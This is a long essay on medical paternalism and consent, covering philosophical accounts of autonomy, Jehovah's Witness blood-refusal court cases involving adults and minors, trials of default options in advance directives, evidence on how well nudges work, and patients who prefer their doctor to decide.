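A defender of the fallibility rationale can say, correctly, that a ban on secret examinations prevents abuse by other surgeons, but this makes the wrong to this man depend on what somebody else might do to another patient. Self-ownership explains why he in particular has a complaint, and bodily integrity also explains why the examination is so much worse than a touch on the cheek.

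### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch thinks the word "autonomy" covers two values. *Non-alienation* means that a person's life follows her own deep commitments. *Sovereignty* means that she has the last word on a matter. His example of sovereignty is a father whose daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass the salt. He understands the risk and asks again. Salt is hardly central to his identity, so her refusal does not alienate him from his values, but how much salt he puts on his dinner is still his decision.

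The two values can conflict when a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. In Enoch's examples, one patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith is part of who she is, and another is a man terrified of needles, who may well see his fear as something to overcome. Overriding either refusal would violate the patient's sovereignty by taking away the final decision. It would also violate the Christian Scientist's deepest commitments, but it might help the man live the life he wants.

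If both patients arrive unconscious, Enoch thinks doctors may give the anxious man blood, even though he would have refused it if awake. Nobody has to hold him down, and he does not identify with the objection that remains. The Christian Scientist's commitment still counts while she is unconscious. Enoch is less sure what to do when the patients are awake, and leaves open whether doctors may transfuse the anxious man against his protests.

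This distinction matters when someone claims to know what a patient "really" wants. A wife, a doctor or one of the preference predictors described earlier might show that the patient's refusal goes against his deepest values, which is relevant to non-alienation. But if the decision is his to make, what he would have decided under other conditions doesn't settle it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch adds that paternalism can bring a weak-willed person's life closer to his commitments and still violate his sovereignty.

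Enoch does not say exactly which matters fall within a person's sovereignty, or why. He suspects that sovereignty may ultimately depend on non-alienation, because people who have the final say usually live more in keeping with their values. If that were its only basis, sovereignty would count for much less when a patient clearly acts against his own values.

### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that respecting autonomy does people too much harm. She imagines a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. She argues that many ordinary choices are like this, because people reason badly about how to reach their own goals and more information often does not help. She proposes banning cigarettes, limiting restaurant portions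 and forcing people to save, wherever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including psychological ones.

Most people already accept something similar with prescription drugs. A patient may spend weeks reading about a medicine and still need a doctor's permission to buy it. Conly also criticizes the distinction between soft and hard paternalism because there is no sharp boundary between being informed and being ignorant. A motorcyclist without a helmet knows that he might crash, but he may never have vividly imagined life with a brain injury.

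The anti-freeze drinker would put down the glass if he believed the facts, but some smokers would keep smoking however vividly they imagined cancer. Conly replies that smokers typically wish they had never started, which is a fair reason for making it harder to start. But a 70-year-old who enjoys two cigarettes a day and accepts the risk may have made no mistake. Banning cigarettes would force on him somebody else's view of how much his pleasure matters. *Against Paternalism* makes the broader objection that respecting people means taking their rights seriously as well as caring about their welfare. Conly would answer that watching someone ruin his life is not respectful.

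A more awkward question for her is who should do the overriding, since doctors and legislators have the same reasoning flaws as everyone else. She accepts this, and says that weaknesses everyone shares give no group a claim to rule the others. She wants elected governments to make paternalistic laws. A legislature that has months to study smoking may avoid mistakes that people make with a cigarette in their hand. It is less clear how this would help decide what to do with a single patient on a ward, where her cost-benefit test gives no fixed answer. The fear and sedation would count against forcing dialysis on C, but a good enough prognosis could outweigh them.

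*How wrong is Paternalism?* also challenges the autonomy rationale. It argues that neither well-being nor autonomy adequately explains why people accept interference with choices that harm others much more readily than interference with choices that harm only the chooser. Arneson's idea of responsibility partially explains the difference, because the chooser has accepted the consequences of her decision and other people have not. But it does not show that the difference is large enough to rule out all paternalism.

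### An adviser who is almost never wrong

Suppose an adviser, human or machine, had a medical error rate close to zero. On the fallibility rationale, the case for letting it override patients would grow, but only up to the limit set by *v*. If the adviser could also predict which patients would later be glad of the treatment, most of that limit would disappear. Using force would still be harmful, whoever controlled the adviser might misuse it, and such an adviser would be difficult to identify. These are serious worries, but better institutions could reduce them, and Conly's test would then permit more and more coercion.

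On Dworkin's integrity view, the adviser's accuracy would give patients a better reason to listen, but it would not give the adviser a right to command patients who could still direct their own lives. Self-ownership and bodily integrity would also be unaffected, because treating someone without permission is a trespass however clever the adviser is. The worry about domination might grow, because patients would find it hard to challenge an adviser that almost nobody could catch in a mistake.

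Enoch's two values could conflict if an adviser knew a patient's deepest commitments better than the patient did. Overriding the patient could sometimes bring his life closer to those commitments, but it would still take away his last word. If such an adviser had told C that her kidneys were certain to recover, the argument from doctors' fallibility would have given her much less protection. But she wanted the dialysis to stop even on days when she believed she could get better.

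## Refusing blood: Jehovah's Witness adults and children

Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood often accept everything their doctors tell them about the danger. They refuse because they believe God forbids it, so better medical evidence would not change their decision. Judges in many countries uphold such refusals by adults but usually override refusals for children, including some teenagers whose doctors think they are fully able to decide.

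### What Witnesses refuse, and what changed in 2026

Witnesses take the biblical command to "abstain from blood" (Acts 15) to cover transfusion as well as food. For decades their leaders told them to refuse whole blood from another person and its four main components: red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. Members could decide for themselves about smaller fractions made from these, such as albumin and immunoglobulins. Many also accepted cell salvage, in which a machine collects the blood a patient loses in surgery, cleans it and returns it. Members were not supposed to store their own blood before an operation.

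AABB's *Jehovah's Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026) reports that on 20 March 2026 the leadership let each member decide whether to accept a transfusion of their own blood. The change helps someone with a planned operation but does little for someone bleeding after a car crash. A critic quoted in the Cult Education Institute's *I was pressured into refusing a blood transfusion aged 11* noted that stored red cells last only 35 days.

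A much larger change followed on 18 September. Under the Jehovah's Witnesses' announcement *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, members may choose whether to accept any of the four main components from a donor. Whole blood is still forbidden, but hospitals mostly transfuse components, so the religion no longer forbids most transfusions. Some Witnesses will keep refusing. AJWRB (2026), a group that campaigns against the blood policy, warns doctors that religious permission is not patient consent, and that many Witnesses carry refusal cards they signed under the old rule. All the court cases below arose before September.

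The danger of refusing blood depends on how far a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has fallen. A healthy adult has roughly 12 to 17 grams per decilitre. Jeffrey Carson and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients who had declined blood for religious reasons. None of the patients whose lowest level after surgery was between 7.1 and 8 died within 30 days, but about a third of those whose lowest level was between 4.1 and 5 did. Below 8, each further drop of one gram per decilitre multiplied the odds of death by about 2.5, though Aryeh Shander and colleagues estimated closer to 1.8 in a 2014 follow-up.

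These studies can't show how many of the patients who died would have survived with a transfusion, because heavy bleeding and serious illness both lower haemoglobin and kill people in other ways. The figures also come from surgical patients. Wiser and Gauer (2024), in *Approaches to a Patient With Anemia Who Is Refusing a Blood Transfusion*, describe a 33-year-old Witness whose haemoglobin level was 4.9 after a long history of heavy periods. People usually tolerate a slow fall better than a sudden one, so her risk was probably lower than that of a surgical patient at the same level.

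### Adults who refuse

Doctors transfused Bernice Brooks, a Witness who had made her refusal clear, after a judge appointed someone to consent for her. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the judge's order in 1965 (*The End of an Absolute*, Bioethics Today, 2026).

In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a doctor had committed battery by giving blood to an unconscious patient who carried a card refusing it. Georgette Malette had been taken to hospital after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found the signed card in her purse, which refused blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her blood anyway when her condition became critical, and continued after her daughter told him to stop. Malette recovered and sued him. The judges accepted that he had acted in good faith and probably saved her life, but upheld her award of 20,000 Canadian dollars.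 Shulman had wondered whether the card still reflected her wishes, but the court found nothing to support that doubt and would not let doctors set a refusal aside on speculation.

Two years later, in *Re T*, the case cited earlier on serious decisions and capacity, the English Court of Appeal found good grounds to doubt a patient's refusal of blood. T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she was injured in a car accident. Her mother was a devout Witness, but T had never joined. She refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, and hospital staff told her that transfusions were seldom necessary and that there were alternatives. Her baby was stillborn, she was put on a ventilator, and her father and boyfriend asked the court to allow a transfusion. The judges allowed it because her mother's influence had undermined the refusal and T had not known how much danger she might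 face. They did not question a capable adult's right to refuse.

Doctors therefore often have to find out quickly whether a refusal is really the patient's own. *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights case, shows how badly this can go wrong. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Witness living in Soria, Spain, learned in 2017 that she needed surgery for a fibroid in her womb. She signed two documents refusing transfusions even to save her life, and filed one, an advance directive, in the official regional register.

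On 6 June 2018 she was admitted to hospital with serious bleeding and signed another refusal. By the next morning her haemoglobin was 4.7. She agreed to go to La Paz hospital in Madrid, about 240 km away, which was known for treating patients without blood transfusions. She expected doctors there to block the arteries feeding the fibroid.

While she was in the ambulance, three anaesthetists at La Paz faxed a duty judge for instructions. They wrote that a Witness was on her way and had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". In fact she had refused only blood, in writing. The fax did not give her name. An hour later, after consulting a forensic doctor and a prosecutor, the judge authorised whatever treatment was necessary to save her life.

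Pindo Mulla was fully alert when she arrived. Nobody told her about the order or asked for her consent to the operation. Surgeons removed her womb, she bled heavily, and they gave her three transfusions of red cells. She found out about the transfusions the next day and later compared them to rape.

The Spanish appeal court rejected her complaint. It set aside her advance directive because she had been conscious and able to decide for herself at the time, though nobody had asked her. It set aside the hospital form because the copy in the file lacked her signature, but in 2020 the hospital gave her a copy that both she and the doctor had signed.

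She won her case at the European Court of Human Rights, which held that a competent adult may freely refuse treatment even if she will die, but that this right is not absolute because states also have a duty to protect life. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's commentary *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights* quotes the rule for emergencies. Doctors must be sure that the patient has capacity, is deciding freely and understands the consequences, and that the refusal is clear, specific and current. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt, and if they can't, they should save the patient's life.

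The judges did not dispute that Pindo Mulla's case was urgent or that her life was saved. Spain lost because the duty judge decided without essential facts about her written refusals, she had no chance to supply those facts, and the Spanish courts never properly considered whether she had been able to decide for herself. The court awarded her 12,000 euros and left each country to settle whether advance directives are binding.

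The emergency rule is sensible when doubt is real, as it was with T. A doctor who transfuses by mistake gravely wrongs the patient, but one who withholds blood by mistake kills someone who wanted to live. However, staff who would rather transfuse can stay in doubt by not asking. The duty to make reasonable efforts to find out the patient's wishes guards against this. With Pindo Mulla, staff could have settled the doubt by asking a single question.

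The 2026 change of doctrine makes doubt about earlier refusals more likely. If paramedics now find an unconscious Witness with a card from 2019 refusing red cells, she may still hold that view or may be relieved that she no longer has to. For a conscious patient, the change makes very little legal difference. Pindo Mulla's right to refuse red cells never depended on whether her church was right about them, so it would be just as strong today if she still objected.

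### Why parents cannot refuse for a child

The American rule on children comes from a case about selling religious literature. Sarah Prince, a Witness, was the guardian of her nine-year-old niece, who joined her in distributing the literature on the street. A Massachusetts court convicted Prince under child labour laws, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Justice Rutledge wrote that parents may choose to become martyrs, but may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose for themselves. Witnesses had no doctrine on transfusion at the time, but when they later adopted one, judges applied Rutledge's reasoning to it.

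Bioethics Today describes a later case in which social workers in San Diego obtained emergency orders to give Angelica Niebla transfusions when she was twelve and fifteen, against her parents' wishes. A federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of the family's claims in 1992.

An adult has the right to refuse treatment because she has authority over her own body, but she has no such authority over anyone else's. Parents have power over a child's treatment so that they can look after the child. They may make many debatable choices, but a choice that will probably kill the child defeats the purpose of that power.

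Witness parents may answer that they *are* looking after the child, because forbidden blood could deprive her of eternal life. A judge doesn't have to decide whether they are right about God, because a six-year-old must survive if she is to grow up and decide for herself whether to share their faith.

### Teenagers who can decide

This reasoning works less well for a teenager who already shares the faith and can explain why. In England, the leading authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *E v Northern Care Alliance* (2021), which concerned two capable minors who refused blood before possible surgery. It set out three stages for a judge:

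1. Establish the facts, including how likely the patient is to need blood and what would happen if she needed it and did not get it.
2. Decide whether to rule now or wait, which depends on whether a court could make a fair decision in time if a crisis came.
3. Work out what is in the patient's best interests, weighing the preservation of life against personal autonomy.

Lady Tait adopted these stages for Scotland in her opinion *In the Petition of A Scottish Health Board* (2025). Child A, aged 14, was about to have a procedure that always causes some bleeding but very rarely requires a transfusion. She refused the four main components of blood but accepted smaller fractions. Her doctors were satisfied that she had capacity, and the lawyer appointed to look into her interests found her mature, articulate and thoroughly informed.

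Tait found that a dangerous haemorrhage was very unlikely but could kill Child A or damage her brain. She thought it best to rule in advance because a bleeding patient could not wait for a hearing. In assessing Child A's best interests, Tait gave weight to her religious views but put her life first, and authorised blood as a last resort until 14 days after the procedure. Child A had expected such an order and said she would accept it as long as the doctors tried everything else first.

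Mr Justice Cobb (2024), in *Re J (Blood Transfusion: Older Child: Jehovah's Witness)*, had used the same three stages in England and reached the opposite result. J was 17 years and 7 months old, an apprentice electrician with a blocked left kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not remember transfusing anyone. But another surgeon told the court he did not want to stand in an operating theatre "watching a child die" when he could prevent it.

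J told the court he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke up with someone else's blood in his veins. Cobb called the decision extremely finely balanced. He refused to authorise transfusion because J was mature, nearly an adult and likely to have a much worse life if a transfusion saved him. The operation went well, but the surgeons had expected it to whichever way Cobb ruled.

Both judges stressed that a transfusion was unlikely, but this matters less than it seems. Let *p* be the chance that the patient will need blood to survive. Let *L* be the value to her of surviving, *T* the harm of being transfused against her will, and *D* the distress of facing an order even if doctors never use it. If blood would save her and she would die without it, an order does more good than harm when:

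*p* × (*L* − *T*) > *D*

A small *p* reduces the chance of saving her and the chance of violating her by the same proportion, so it can't change the decision unless *D* is substantial. Otherwise, a judge who thinks that life outweighs the violation should make the order however unlikely the bleed is. *D* was probably larger for J than for Child A. J said that if there was a risk of forced transfusion, he would rather have a smaller, temporary procedure first and the rest after he turned 18, although his surgeons advised against this. Child A was ready to accept an order, so *D* was small for her.

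Counting distress in this way has the awkward result that a teenager who promises to respect the court is easier to override than one who says he will be tormented. Lawyers for a future patient like Child A might therefore emphasise their client's distress. The age difference is a better reason for the two outcomes, since J was more than three years older and would soon have the final say anyway.

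In Canada, the Supreme Court reached a compromise in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). A.C. was a 14-year-old Witness with internal bleeding from Crohn's disease. Psychiatrists had found that she understood her illness and that she might die, but a judge ordered a transfusion, and she recovered. She argued that it was unconstitutional to let judges decide for capable patients just because they were under 16. The majority upheld the law because judges must give a young person's views more weight as her maturity increases, and in some cases her wishes may settle what her best interests are. One judge dissented, arguing that a capable girl should have the chance to prove that the decision was hers to make.

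### Incapacity, pressure and the adult the child will become

Incapacity is the simplest reason for treating children differently, and it clearly applies to a six-year-old. But it can't explain the orders against Child A and A.C., whose doctors found them able to decide. A defender of the orders could say that ordinary tests of capacity miss something about adolescents. Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They found that the ability to reason without time pressure or strong emotion reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint continued to develop into adulthood. These findings give some reason for caution about a refusal at 14, but much less for caution about J's refusal, which he had thought about for months.

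Pressure from family and congregation is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 the Irish High Court considered the case of E, a 16-year-old who was 37 weeks pregnant and had refused blood with her parents' support. Irish Legal News's *Court authorises blood transfusion for 16-year-old pregnant Jehovah's Witness* reports that she told her court-appointed guardian she was not "strongly into her religion at the moment", and that it would be easier if someone else decided. The guardian thought the court should relieve E of the pressure. Her doctor believed she could not truly weigh the information.

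Mr Justice Heslin authorised transfusion as a last resort. Irish law required him to find a "failure of parental duty". He explained that loving and sincere parents can fail in this sense, because the test concerns the effect on the child. His order also let E receive blood without having to choose it in front of her family.

Not every teenager is like E. In J's case, Cobb found no sign that his parents had influenced him, though a child who has grown up in a faith may feel pressure that no judge can detect. Until September 2026, a Witness who willingly accepted red cells could lose her place in the congregation, and other members might then shun her. A 14-year-old who lives with her parents has more to fear from this than most adults do. But adults face pressure too, as T did, and the court responded by examining what had happened to her. The risk of pressure is a reason to interview every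 young patient alone and examine the answers closely, but it does not justify overriding a patient who passes that scrutiny.

Feinberg, the defender of soft paternalism, argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should protect the choices a child will be able to make when she grows up. In a passage Cobb quotes from *Re W*, a 1992 case about a 16-year-old with anorexia, one of the judges similarly described a duty to ensure as far as possible that children survive to 18, when they are free to do as they wish with their lives.

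The events of 2026 illustrate this argument. If Child A had bled to death in December 2025 for lack of red cells, she would have died about nine months before her church let members accept them. If she had lived, she might have gone on refusing, but she would have been the one to decide. This argument is the best of the three because it applies even if she was fully capable and under no pressure.

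But adults change their minds too, and nobody proposes to transfuse a 25-year-old Witness because she might leave the faith at 30. Age must therefore matter for other reasons, probably that an adult has had some years to test her beliefs away from her parents, and that overriding a minor takes away her final say only for a short, fixed time. Both reasons are strong at 14 but weak five months before an eighteenth birthday, because the patient will be much the same person after it. J would also have had to live with the transfusion as an adult, which might have spoiled the future that the order was meant to protect.

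### Consent without refusal

In England, a patient aged 16 or 17 has a statutory right to consent to treatment even if her parents object, but she has no matching right to refuse it. Critics of the sliding scale of capacity complained that a man with mild dementia has no real choice if doctors will honour only one of his answers, and the same complaint seems to apply to her.

Lord Donaldson, another of the judges in *Re W*, explained the law by comparing consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. On this view, Parliament gave 16-year-olds the power to consent so that doctors could treat them without that risk, and it had no need to give them a veto as well. This makes sense of the law, but it concedes the critics' point, because a power that exists to protect the doctor is not the same as authority over one's own body.

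The Scottish position is odder. Tait held that a child with the capacity to consent necessarily has the capacity to withhold consent, but ruled that a court may still override her. This approach is at least candid, since nobody had to pretend that Child A understood less than she did.

These teenagers can make many of their own medical decisions. A girl of 16 can accept an operation her parents oppose, and if she refuses a minor treatment, the matter will almost never reach a judge. If it does, the judge should start out strongly inclined to follow her wishes. But when her life is at stake, she has only a right to be heard.

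J won his case, but he could refuse blood only because a judge agreed that it was best for him. Cobb declared it lawful for the doctors to withhold blood because that was J's decision and because it was in his best interests. C, by contrast, could stop her dialysis even if the judge thought her unwise.

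## Steering patients without forcing them

Few patients come before a judge, as J and C did. Doctors influence most decisions more subtly, through the order in which they mention the options or a box already ticked on a form. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such influences *nudges*. They defined a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) treats this definition as standard. A nudged patient can still refuse, so the arguments against force do not settle whether doctors may nudge her.

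### When someone may step in

In Mill's original version of Enoch's bridge example, an official may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Most treatment decisions resemble Mill's second case, in which the bridge is only risky. If the man is a sane adult, the official may warn him but must then let him cross, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger.

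In his account of soft paternalism, Feinberg held that choices are more or less voluntary, and that ignorance, panic, drugs and pressure from other people make them less so. He thought the state may briefly hold someone back just to find out how voluntary their choice is. He also required a choice to be more voluntary as the possible harm became more serious and harder to reverse.

A man who refuses heart surgery ten minutes after hearing that he needs it might be in shock, so on Feinberg's account his doctor may press him to wait until morning. If he still refuses after a night's sleep and a clear explanation, a soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere, though a hard paternalist such as Conly might coerce him.

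Soft and hard paternalism differ in which choices they interfere with, not in how much force they use, so a doctor who uses a nudge to change a patient's informed decision still needs a hard paternalist's justification.

### From advice to compulsion

Suppose a doctor wants a reluctant patient to have a bowel cancer test. She could *persuade* him by explaining how many deaths the test prevents. She could *frame* the facts by telling him how many people survive when doctors find the cancer early, instead of how many die. She could make the test the *default* by sending him an appointment that he has to cancel if he doesn't want it. His insurer could offer an *incentive*, such as £50 for turning up. A law could *compel* him to have the test.

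Methods of steering patients range from persuasion to compulsion, and each step limits their choice more than the one before. Persuasion and framing leave every option open, a default requires patients to act if they want something else, an incentive changes what they gain or lose by refusing, and compulsion removes the option to refuse. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public health measures on a similar "intervention ladder".

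But the ladder does not rank methods by how openly they work. The patient can see the £50 and turn it down, but he may never notice that his doctor quoted the survival rate and left out the death rate. Someone who minds manipulation more than pressure might prefer the payment to the selective use of statistics.

### What a ticked box does

Framing can be even subtler than McNeil's switch from the chance of dying to the chance of living. A doctor can make a prognosis feel more hopeful just by putting the good news at the beginning and the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent debate about whether this invalidates consent.

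A patient may accept a default, such as a pre-ticked box, because changing it is a bother, because she takes it as the hospital's recommendation, or because she compares every other option with it. A patient who takes it as a recommendation is doing something close to following advice, unlike one who is just too tired to change it.

Some of the best evidence from real patients concerns advance directives, in which people give instructions for their treatment in case they later cannot decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable chest diseases one of three forms. One form had comfort care already marked, along with refusals of feeding tubes, resuscitation and other life support. Another had life extension and acceptance of the same treatments marked.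 The third had nothing marked. All three offered the same options, and patients could reject a marked choice by crossing it out and initialling another.

Halpern's group later ran a larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, reported in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020). The table gives the results for patients who returned valid forms, 94 in the 2013 trial and 264 in the 2020 trial.

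| Form | Chose comfort care (2013) | Refused a feeding tube (2013) | Chose comfort care (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care marked | 77% | 54% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 45% | 49.5% |
| Life extension marked | 43% | 26% | 37.5% |

In the 2013 trial, changing the default changed the share of patients choosing comfort care by 34 percentage points. If the pre-ticked box didn't push anyone towards the opposite choice, about a third of patients would have chosen whichever option was ticked, and the rest would have given the same answer on either form.

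After the patients in the 2013 trial returned their forms, a researcher phoned them to explain how defaults work and how the other forms differed. The researcher then read each patient's choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 patients reconsidered. One only appointed a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never returned a new form, so nobody changed an instruction about care. Two months later, average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

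Halpern and colleagues concluded that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. This is plausible, because people rarely make such choices and get little chance to learn from the results. But the phone call worked like another default, since each patient heard that a choice was already on record and could keep it by doing nothing. Sending everyone a new, unmarked form and comparing the answers would have been a better test.

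In the 2020 trial, the defaults changed what patients wrote in their directives but made no detectable difference to their time outside hospital, their quality of life or where they died. One likely reason for this result is that a directive matters only if the patient can no longer decide and somebody consults it. The result makes the nudge look both less dangerous and less useful.

### How strong nudges are

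Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. The measure *d* compares the nudged group with a control group:

*d* = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. For IQ it is 15 points, so an effect of 0.43 standard deviations would be like raising someone's IQ by about six and a half points.

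Published results may overstate how well nudges work, though. If twenty teams test a useless nudge on small samples, a few will get impressive results by chance, and journals will publish those while the rest go unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of how missing studies distort an average, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data best. After this adjustment, the average effect fell to 0.04, and the effect on health behaviour fell from 0.31 to 0.01. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had any average effect.

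In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They said the claim in their title does not apply to defaults.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial from two large American nudge units, teams that test such methods for governments. The 126 trials covered more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point average may still be a little high, since Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive evidence that the units had left some unfavourable results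 out of their reports.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and "boosts" (attempts to improve people's decision skills). After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.063, but effects varied widely.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average effect near zero doesn't mean that nudges do nothing. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which would mean that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Replication Index estimates that about 70% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

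The average also combines very different nudges. One of the largest effects in the Mertens data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more after it served bigger portions. A doctor deciding whether to use a particular nudge should care more about trials of that nudge than about the average. Halpern's two randomised trials are good evidence that defaults change what patients put on a form, regardless of how well reminder letters work on taxpayers.

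### The case for nudging towards expert advice

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some default is unavoidable. Even an advance directive left blank has one, because if the patient becomes unable to decide, doctors and relatives will decide for her, and routine care tends towards prolonging life. If every form has a default, it seems perverse not to use the one experts think best. Patients with no settled view would benefit without having to study the question, and anyone who disagreed could opt out.

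The argument shows that somebody will set the default, but not that the default should follow expert opinion. A hospital could instead use whatever most patients choose when nobody steers them, or require patients to mark an answer on the form themselves.

Halpern's figures suggest that even a default based on majority opinion would mislead many people. Suppose the answers on the unmarked forms show what patients really want. In the 2013 trial, marking comfort care then moved 16 patients in 100 away from what they wanted, and marking life extension moved 18. In the 2020 trial, the numbers were 14 and 12. These differences are too small to favour either default. (The unmarked form in the 2013 trial also listed comfort care first, which may have given it an advantage.)

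An expert who sets a default is also guessing what patients want. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 58.1% of those given an unmarked form chose life extension and 16.3% chose comfort. When comfort was already marked on the form, 32.6% chose life extension and the same share chose comfort. A hospital that copied a comfort default from Pennsylvania would have steered many of these patients away from the life extension they would otherwise have chosen.

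Critics also say nudging is manipulation, because it changes people's decisions without giving them reasons. Dung reports an argument that a doctor seeking consent owes the patient the whole truth, which nudging doesn't provide. This objection is strongest for something like a life-changing operation and much weaker for an appointment letter.

Nudging could also make patients trust their doctors less. A woman who finds that her hospital had already ticked "no feeding tube" for her may wonder if it was trying to save money. The high satisfaction scores in the 2013 trial are somewhat reassuring, but those patients had volunteered for a study and knew that their form would be chosen at random.

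Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by nudging doctors instead of patients. A nudge can encourage a doctor to ask what a patient wants from her care, and the patient still gives her own answer. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of nudges that encourage clinicians to have these conversations. On average, the odds of a conversation were about four times as high with a nudge. But the studies were weak, and their results varied so widely that a nudge in a new hospital might even make these conversations less common.

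### Disclosed and easy to resist

A common proposal is that a nudge is acceptable if the doctor discloses it and the patient can easily resist it. The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that disclosure would spoil the effect, because nudges "work best in the dark". But Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges worked at least as well as hidden ones. Nearly nine in ten of the results concerned defaults, however, and almost all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

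This is good news for doctors who want to nudge honestly, but it also means disclosure may not protect patients much, because a warning that doesn't change what people do doesn't help those whom the nudge is steering toward the wrong choice. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. A patient with firm views will therefore probably cross out a pre-ticked option she dislikes, but a patient who has no idea what she wants at the end of her life doesn't have that protection.

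It is also unclear what "easy to resist" means. Halpern's patients needed only a pen to override the default, yet it apparently decided the answer for a third of them. Almost every default is easy to resist if that means resisting takes little effort, but no effective nudge qualifies if it means that people who would otherwise have chosen differently still do so. Dung adds that a weak nudge can be harder to justify than a strong one, because it does less good while some objections to it, such as its secrecy, remain just as strong.

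Doctors should have to disclose that they are steering a patient and make the steering easy to resist, but they should also find out what the patient wants to achieve. If a man has told his doctor that he wants to live to see his grandson grow up, she can book his cancer test and tell him how to cancel it, because she is helping him pursue his own aim. If she books it because she thinks he ought to want a longer life, he has not agreed to the aim, even if he can easily cancel the test.

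### When governments choose the default

Governments set defaults for millions of people. British employers must enrol most workers in a pension unless they opt out, and since 2020 English law has treated most adults as willing organ donors unless they have said otherwise. According to Maier and colleagues, more than 40 countries have nudge units. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, the oldest, began inside the government in 2010 and now works outside it, often under government contracts.

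Officials can't ask every worker what he is trying to achieve, and a pension default that suits many people might not suit a man who would do better to pay off expensive debts first. The authority to choose the aim therefore has to come from somewhere else, and in a democracy it usually comes from elected legislators. Parliament passed the pension and organ donation laws after public debate. Officials who reword a tax reminder also have fairly strong authority, since the tax is already compulsory. They would have less if they decided by themselves that people should eat less meat and rearranged every public canteen to encourage it.

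People seem to accept more steering from governments than from doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many would support smoke-free bars partly because the ban makes smoking less respectable, but would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient for smelling of smoke. One possible reason is that the ban applies to everyone and voters can campaign to repeal it. To do that, they need to know what the government is doing and whether it works. Maier and colleagues could not obtain the Behavioural Insights Team's plans for analysing its trials, although the American government's own unit publishes its plans.

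Elections also show that a nudge isn't justified just because it is disclosed and easy to resist. Suppose officials printed ballots with the experts' preferred candidate already marked, announced this and let voters cross out the mark. Hardly anyone would accept such a ballot, because citizens use elections to decide whose aims the government will pursue.

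## Patients who want the doctor to decide

Some patients would rather not make the final decision about their treatment. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was an expert on the oesophagus when he developed cancer at the point where it joins the stomach. After surgery he had to decide about chemotherapy and radiation, and colleagues sent him conflicting advice. In *Arrogance* (1980), he described how he and his family, two of them doctors, became increasingly distraught until a friend told him, "What you need is a doctor." He found one who would take charge and felt immense relief.

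Few patients can have known more about their own disease, so ignorance does not explain why Ingelfinger wanted someone else to decide.

### Information, options and the final say

In 2002, interviewers for the General Social Survey asked 2,765 American adults how far they agreed with the statement "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor" (variable *docdecid*). About 52% agreed at least slightly, but more people strongly disagreed (20%) than strongly agreed (14%).

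In the same survey, 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, including most of the roughly half who wanted to leave the final decision to their doctor. About 44% preferred to rely on their doctor's knowledge rather than look for information themselves, but they may still have wanted their doctor to tell them everything.

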